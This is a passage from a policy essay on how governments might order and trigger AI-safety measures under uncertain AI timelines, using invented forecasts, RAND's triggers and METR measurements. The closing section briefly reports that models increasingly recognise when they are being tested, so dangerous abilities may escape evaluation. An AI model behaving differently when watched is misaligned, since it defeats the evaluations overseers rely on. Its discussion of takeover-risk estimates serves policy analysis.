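SB 1047 shows that letting an agency update a definition helps only if the agency can change every part that might go out of date. The EU's AI Act gives regulators more discretion. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also consider factors such as test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. These provisions have applied only since August 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. They also move decisions from elected legislators to officials, which is why industry resisted the similar clause in SB 53.

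Drafting in advance has the best record of these devices. Australia's gun agreement drew on work from six years earlier, and SB 53 grew quickly in July 2025 because Wiener could reuse ideas from the vetoed bill and the experts' advice. But the Justice Department also had proposals ready in 2001. The difference depends on whether opponents have had a chance to criticise a draft before the emergency, so a government preparing an AI bill for later use should publish it and hold hearings now. Parts that would help an attacker could stay confidential.

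Citizens' panels are meant to address the complaint that consultation is too narrow. The organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them briefings from experts with different views, and ask for recommendations. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues thought more citizen participation in AI policy was desirable but not very likely. Such participation can be quick. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought about 450 randomly chosen people together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The participants favoured making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included such duties.

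The claim that the Taiwanese panel shaped the law comes mainly from the people who ran it. Nearly everyone already disliked the scams, whereas a panel on frontier AI would face a harder subject and more determined lobbying. Its members could reasonably say how much risk they would accept for faster medical progress, or which powers they would trust officials with in an emergency, but they would be less help in deciding whether to set a compute threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

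## Choosing what to start when the arrival date is unknown

A government cannot start every measure at once, because they all need the same few experts and time on a crowded legislative calendar. It has to order them without knowing when the AI systems it is worried about will arrive. A short calculation helps, although the answer depends heavily on the forecast.

### The readiness rule

Suppose work on a measure starts at date s and takes L years, and the dangerous AI system arrives at date T. The measure is ready in time if

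s + L ≤ T

Starting a year later moves the finish from s + L to s + L + 1, so the delay hurts only if AI arrives between those two dates. If AI arrives earlier, the measure would have been too late even without the delay. If it arrives later, the measure is still finished in time.

Take an invented forecast that gives AI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, 6% in 2031 and 36% later. A three-year measure that starts on 1 January 2027 finishes on 1 January 2030, so its chance of being ready in time is

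8% + 6% + 36% = 50%

The same sum for other lead times gives:

| Lead time | Chance of being ready if work starts in January 2027 | If work starts in January 2028 | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 2 years | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 3 years | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| 4 years | 42% | 36% | 6 points |

If all four measures were equally valuable, it would be a mistake under this forecast to start the slowest one first. Putting off the one-year measure loses 15 points of readiness, while putting off the four-year measure loses only 6, because it would probably be late anyway. None of the four helps if AI arrives in 2027, the most likely single year, and only a measure that takes months could. A six-month measure would have an 87.5% chance of being ready before AI arrives, assuming that a 2027 arrival is equally likely at any time that year.

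The order reverses if AI is likely to arrive later. Suppose only the forecast changes, to 5% in 2027, 8% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 14% in 2030, 16% in 2031 and 45% after 2031. A year's delay then lowers the one-year measure's chance of being finished before AI arrives by 8 percentage points, and the four-year measure's by 16. In general, the most urgent of several equally valuable measures is the one that would be finished just before the most likely year of arrival.

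Measures are rarely equally valuable, so each measure's loss of readiness has to be multiplied by its benefit. Under the first forecast, the four-year measure should still go first if it would do more than 2.5 times as much good as the one-year measure (15 ÷ 6 = 2.5). A treaty that prevented a catastrophe might easily do that much more good than a reporting rule.

Under the rule, an overrun also counts the same as a late start, since both push back the finish. Cutting a year from the lead time likewise helps as much as starting a year earlier. A government that has lost time can sometimes recover it by overlapping stages, as Operation Warp Speed did.

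The calculation counts an unfinished measure as worthless, which undervalues slow measures. Half-trained inspectors are better than none, and a programme to secure hospitals protects the first hospitals long before it reaches the last.

### False alarms and the value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile if it reveals that a measure is useless, either because the danger was a false alarm or because the design doesn't work. Suppose a four-year programme costs 10 units, and would prevent 100 units of harm if it works and is ready in time. There is a 30% chance that it is useless, and a year of research would settle the question before the government spent the money. With the first forecast, the expected gains are

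start now: 0.7 × 0.42 × 100 − 10 = 19.4

wait a year: 0.7 × (0.36 × 100 − 10) = 18.2

So the government should start, despite the 30% chance of getting no benefit. If the programme cost 20 units, waiting would be better, at 11.2 against 9.4 for starting. The two choices are equal at a cost of 14. For a one-year measure with the same benefit, they are equal at a cost of 35, because delay reduces its readiness more.

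Economists study such choices as "real options", meaning the right to invest later without an obligation to do so. They usually advise investors who cannot get their money back, and who can wait to learn more, to require more than a small expected profit before committing. In environmental policy, however, the environmental damage may also be irreversible. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes an influential earlier model in which the unrecoverable cost of regulation favours waiting, while the lasting benefit of avoided damage favours acting.

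The choice between waiting and acting early depends on whether people learn faster than the danger grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that in climate models, waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

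Waiting for a better design is easier to defend than waiting for forecasters to agree on when transformative AI will arrive. In a year of trials, a government could learn a lot about whether a secure processor or an inspection method works, but it will probably learn much less about the arrival date. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about the date is unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

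The technology also changes while the government waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, in which a company discovers a technology's dangers by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which knowledge improves over time. Scaling up may be impossible to reverse, and waiting delays the benefits. If a legislature postpones a decision on frontier AI while companies keep scaling up, society may face the risks of scaling without the safety that waiting would otherwise provide.

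A late measure may also do less good, even if it is finished before the worst harm occurs. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works far better before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. This argument applies to harms that spread quickly, such as a flaw in a widely used trading tool, but is weaker for slow changes in employment.

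Starting small can avoid much of the dilemma. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI at once, wait, or run a pilot. Waiting keeps the firm's options open but teaches it nothing about using AI itself, whereas a pilot builds that knowledge and still leaves the large decision for later. In the four-year example, suppose the first year's work costs only 1 of the 10 units and also shows whether the programme is useless. The government then spends the other 9 only if it is worth continuing:

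0.7 × (0.42 × 100 − 9) − 1 = 22.1

Running a pilot first beats both starting in full and waiting, but only if the pilot does work that the full programme would need anyway and the government is willing to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a series of decisions is not a real option unless the possible loss is limited and there is a meaningful choice at the end. A pilot agency does not qualify if everyone expects Congress to renew its budget.

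### Preparing too little and preparing too much

In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues consider the same problem without assigning numbers. They begin with a common argument for planning for early arrival, which is that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulation may be chaotic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared for the 2030s has only trained experts and built testing centres early, and both would be useful in the meantime.

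They then give the arguments against precaution. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, and obstacles to open-source development can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules may also hamper people who use AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions researchers never attempted, while everyone would notice a disaster. And if a small chance of catastrophe justifies any precaution, it is not obvious when to stop spending.

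Sarma and colleagues respond by separating measures that are useful on any timeline from measures that make sense only on some:

| Type of measure | RAND's examples | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Technical experts in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, forums for international coordination | Now |
| Depends on early arrival | Aggressive near-term safety requirements | Only with the assumption stated and a plan to revisit it |
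| Depends on late arrival | Waiting to see how AI affects workers | Only with the assumption stated and a plan to revisit it |

The measures in the first row largely match Winter and Bullock's list. They are a sensible place to start, but even if they are useful on any timeline, governments still have to decide how much effort to put into them and in what order. Under the readiness rule, a testing team that can begin work in a year is much more likely to be in place in time than an international forum that needs five. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own preparations would not mature in time on the shortest timelines, and they advise governments to put quick actions first.

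Decisions are harder for measures that depend on a timeline. Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does much more harm than building a testing centre too soon. They would support research and computing infrastructure continuously, since stopping and restarting is expensive. They would let help for workers wait until there are measurable effects on jobs and wages, but would build the systems for delivering it beforehand. A government that follows this advice is using several timelines at once, which is consistent as long as each one suits the harm being addressed.

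### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Some people would plan as if early arrival were more likely than they believe it is. They argue that preparation may achieve more if AI arrives early. If so, a planner should multiply the probability of each arrival date by the good that preparation would do if AI arrived then, which is sometimes called "leverage".

Leverage is arguably higher on short timelines. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each contributes more, and the danger may be greater because society has had less time to prepare. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney adds that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long one is easier than the reverse, because someone who wrongly expected AI early still has time to change course. Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived.

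In the first invented forecast, that date is in the spring of 2028, while the median is the end of 2029. A government that followed the suggestion literally would drop every measure that needs more than about 16 months, including the four-year measure with a 42% chance of being ready. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh all the dates.

A government can add extra weight for early or late arrival to the readiness calculation. Suppose being ready does twice as much good if AI arrives before 2030. Delaying the one-year measure then loses 30 weighted points (2 × 15) instead of 15, while delaying the four-year measure still loses 6. If being ready instead does twice as much good when AI arrives in 2030 or later, delaying the three-year measure loses 16 points (2 × 8), slightly more than the 15 for the one-year measure. So whether early or late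 arrival gets the extra weight can change which measure a government starts first.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor doubt that the weighting should always favour early arrival. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), they compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. More time lets people who work on AI safety gather money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, that rate would multiply its resources by

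1.10⁸ = 2.1 to 1.25⁸ = 6.0

Taylor and MacAskill also estimate how the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on when automation arrives. A world that avoids a takeover may still suffer a coup or another catastrophe, and they think it would handle those dangers better with more time. Taylor estimates that a future without a takeover would be 29% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54%. By their reasoning, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Both give a lower value for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expect China to be more likely to lead by then and think this would make a good future less likely.

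MacAskill and Taylor admit that these figures are guesses, and say they could have ranked the 2027 world first if they had made the estimates on another day. Their practical advice is more useful than the numbers. People who already understand the field and can start today should concentrate on early arrival, while donors should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year.

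Governments can use the same division, taking quick measures with existing staff and legal powers while using their large budgets to fund institutions that take years to build. The argument from neglect applies less well to governments, because their own decisions largely determine how neglected the problem is, whereas a private researcher can take the size of the field as given.

Ord recommends that governments hedge more against early arrival, but worries that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on early arrival. His example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its value. The same readiness calculation, using the first invented forecast, gives a five-year project that starts in January 2027 only a 36% chance of being ready. Someone who shares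 Ord's forecast should be willing to start many slow projects that look hopeless to someone who expects transformative AI in 2027.

In August 2026 Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median arrival date was 2038, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months. A measure that takes a long time to prepare also has to suit the circumstances when it is finished. By 2035 different companies and a different country might lead in AI, so an institution designed around today's leading American laboratories could be ready on time but poorly suited to the circumstances by then.

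### How much warning a trigger gives

A government need not commit to one forecast if it can change course when evidence arrives. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a response or a review. It is useful only if

warning time ≥ time to confirm + time to decide + time to respond

where the warning time runs from the moment the condition comes true to the moment the harm begins. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain test result comes 12 months before a dangerous system. Officials need three months to confirm the result and two to agree what to do, which leaves seven. A response that takes six months will work. One that takes 24 months will not, unless the government has done at least 17 months of the work beforehand. So triggers cannot replace slow preparation, although they can delay the final, most expensive or most intrusive part of it.

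An earlier trigger gives more time but produces more false alarms. It is probably best to use several triggers, with the least disruptive responses first. An early sign could prompt a review or the hiring of inspectors, while halting a training run would require stronger evidence. Someone also has to be free to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, and an office that can manage one emergency may fail if three triggers go off in the same month.

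### RAND's two triggers in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make governments revise plans that assume transformative AI will arrive late. One is that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is the obvious measure for the software trigger. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, a new model was already at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test could not distinguish a time horizon of less than a day's work from one of more than a week and a half of work.

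METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times behind the measure. The speed of improvement hardly changed. But a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is

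log₂(2.3) × 4 months = 4.8 months

A trigger set at two working weeks, or 80 hours, could therefore go off almost five months early or late. That would use up most of the seven months in the example above.

The wording also leaves open what counts as a project. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests found continued exponential gains on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI might be able to rebuild a large program from a precise specification well before it can decide which program is worth building. A usable trigger would have to specify which of these abilities is required and how often the AI has to succeed, because a model with an 80-hour time horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that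 length.

The research trigger has a similar problem. Anthropic estimated in August that Claude led 26% of its research and development work, up 25 points in six months. Another rise of that size would take the share past the 50% threshold in February 2027. Work that AI "leads" is also not the same as work that AI has "substantially automated". If the second phrase includes tasks that people and AI share, Anthropic may already have passed the threshold.

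Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows how this can go wrong. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

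The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either figure. METR had full access to the evidence and still reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the response starts only when the central estimate passes two, whether anything happens can depend on a dispute over hundredths. It would be better to specify in advance how much confidence is required. If a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm, the response should start once a factor of two is plausible, and by that standard the threshold had already been crossed in August. An outside evaluator should make the judgement, because a company that has to slow down after crossing a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it.

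### Thresholds that passed without a response

Sarma and colleagues propose these triggers but warn against using them to start policies automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to last for years, and spread rapidly among consumers. None of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy. Important thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use such indicators to organise regular reviews, without committing governments to particular responses.

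The history is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it looks. Governments had not promised to do anything when a model passed a bar exam, and passing one did not make the model dangerous. Companies that had made conditional promises sometimes acted on them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

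In those cases the companies responded to a danger they could not rule out, without waiting for proof. That approach matters more as testing gets harder. Bengio and colleagues also find that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed and a trigger that requires proof might never go off. Acting without proof will produce more false alarms. Companies can tolerate them when the response is an extra safeguard, but would resist them much more strongly if each one halted development for months.
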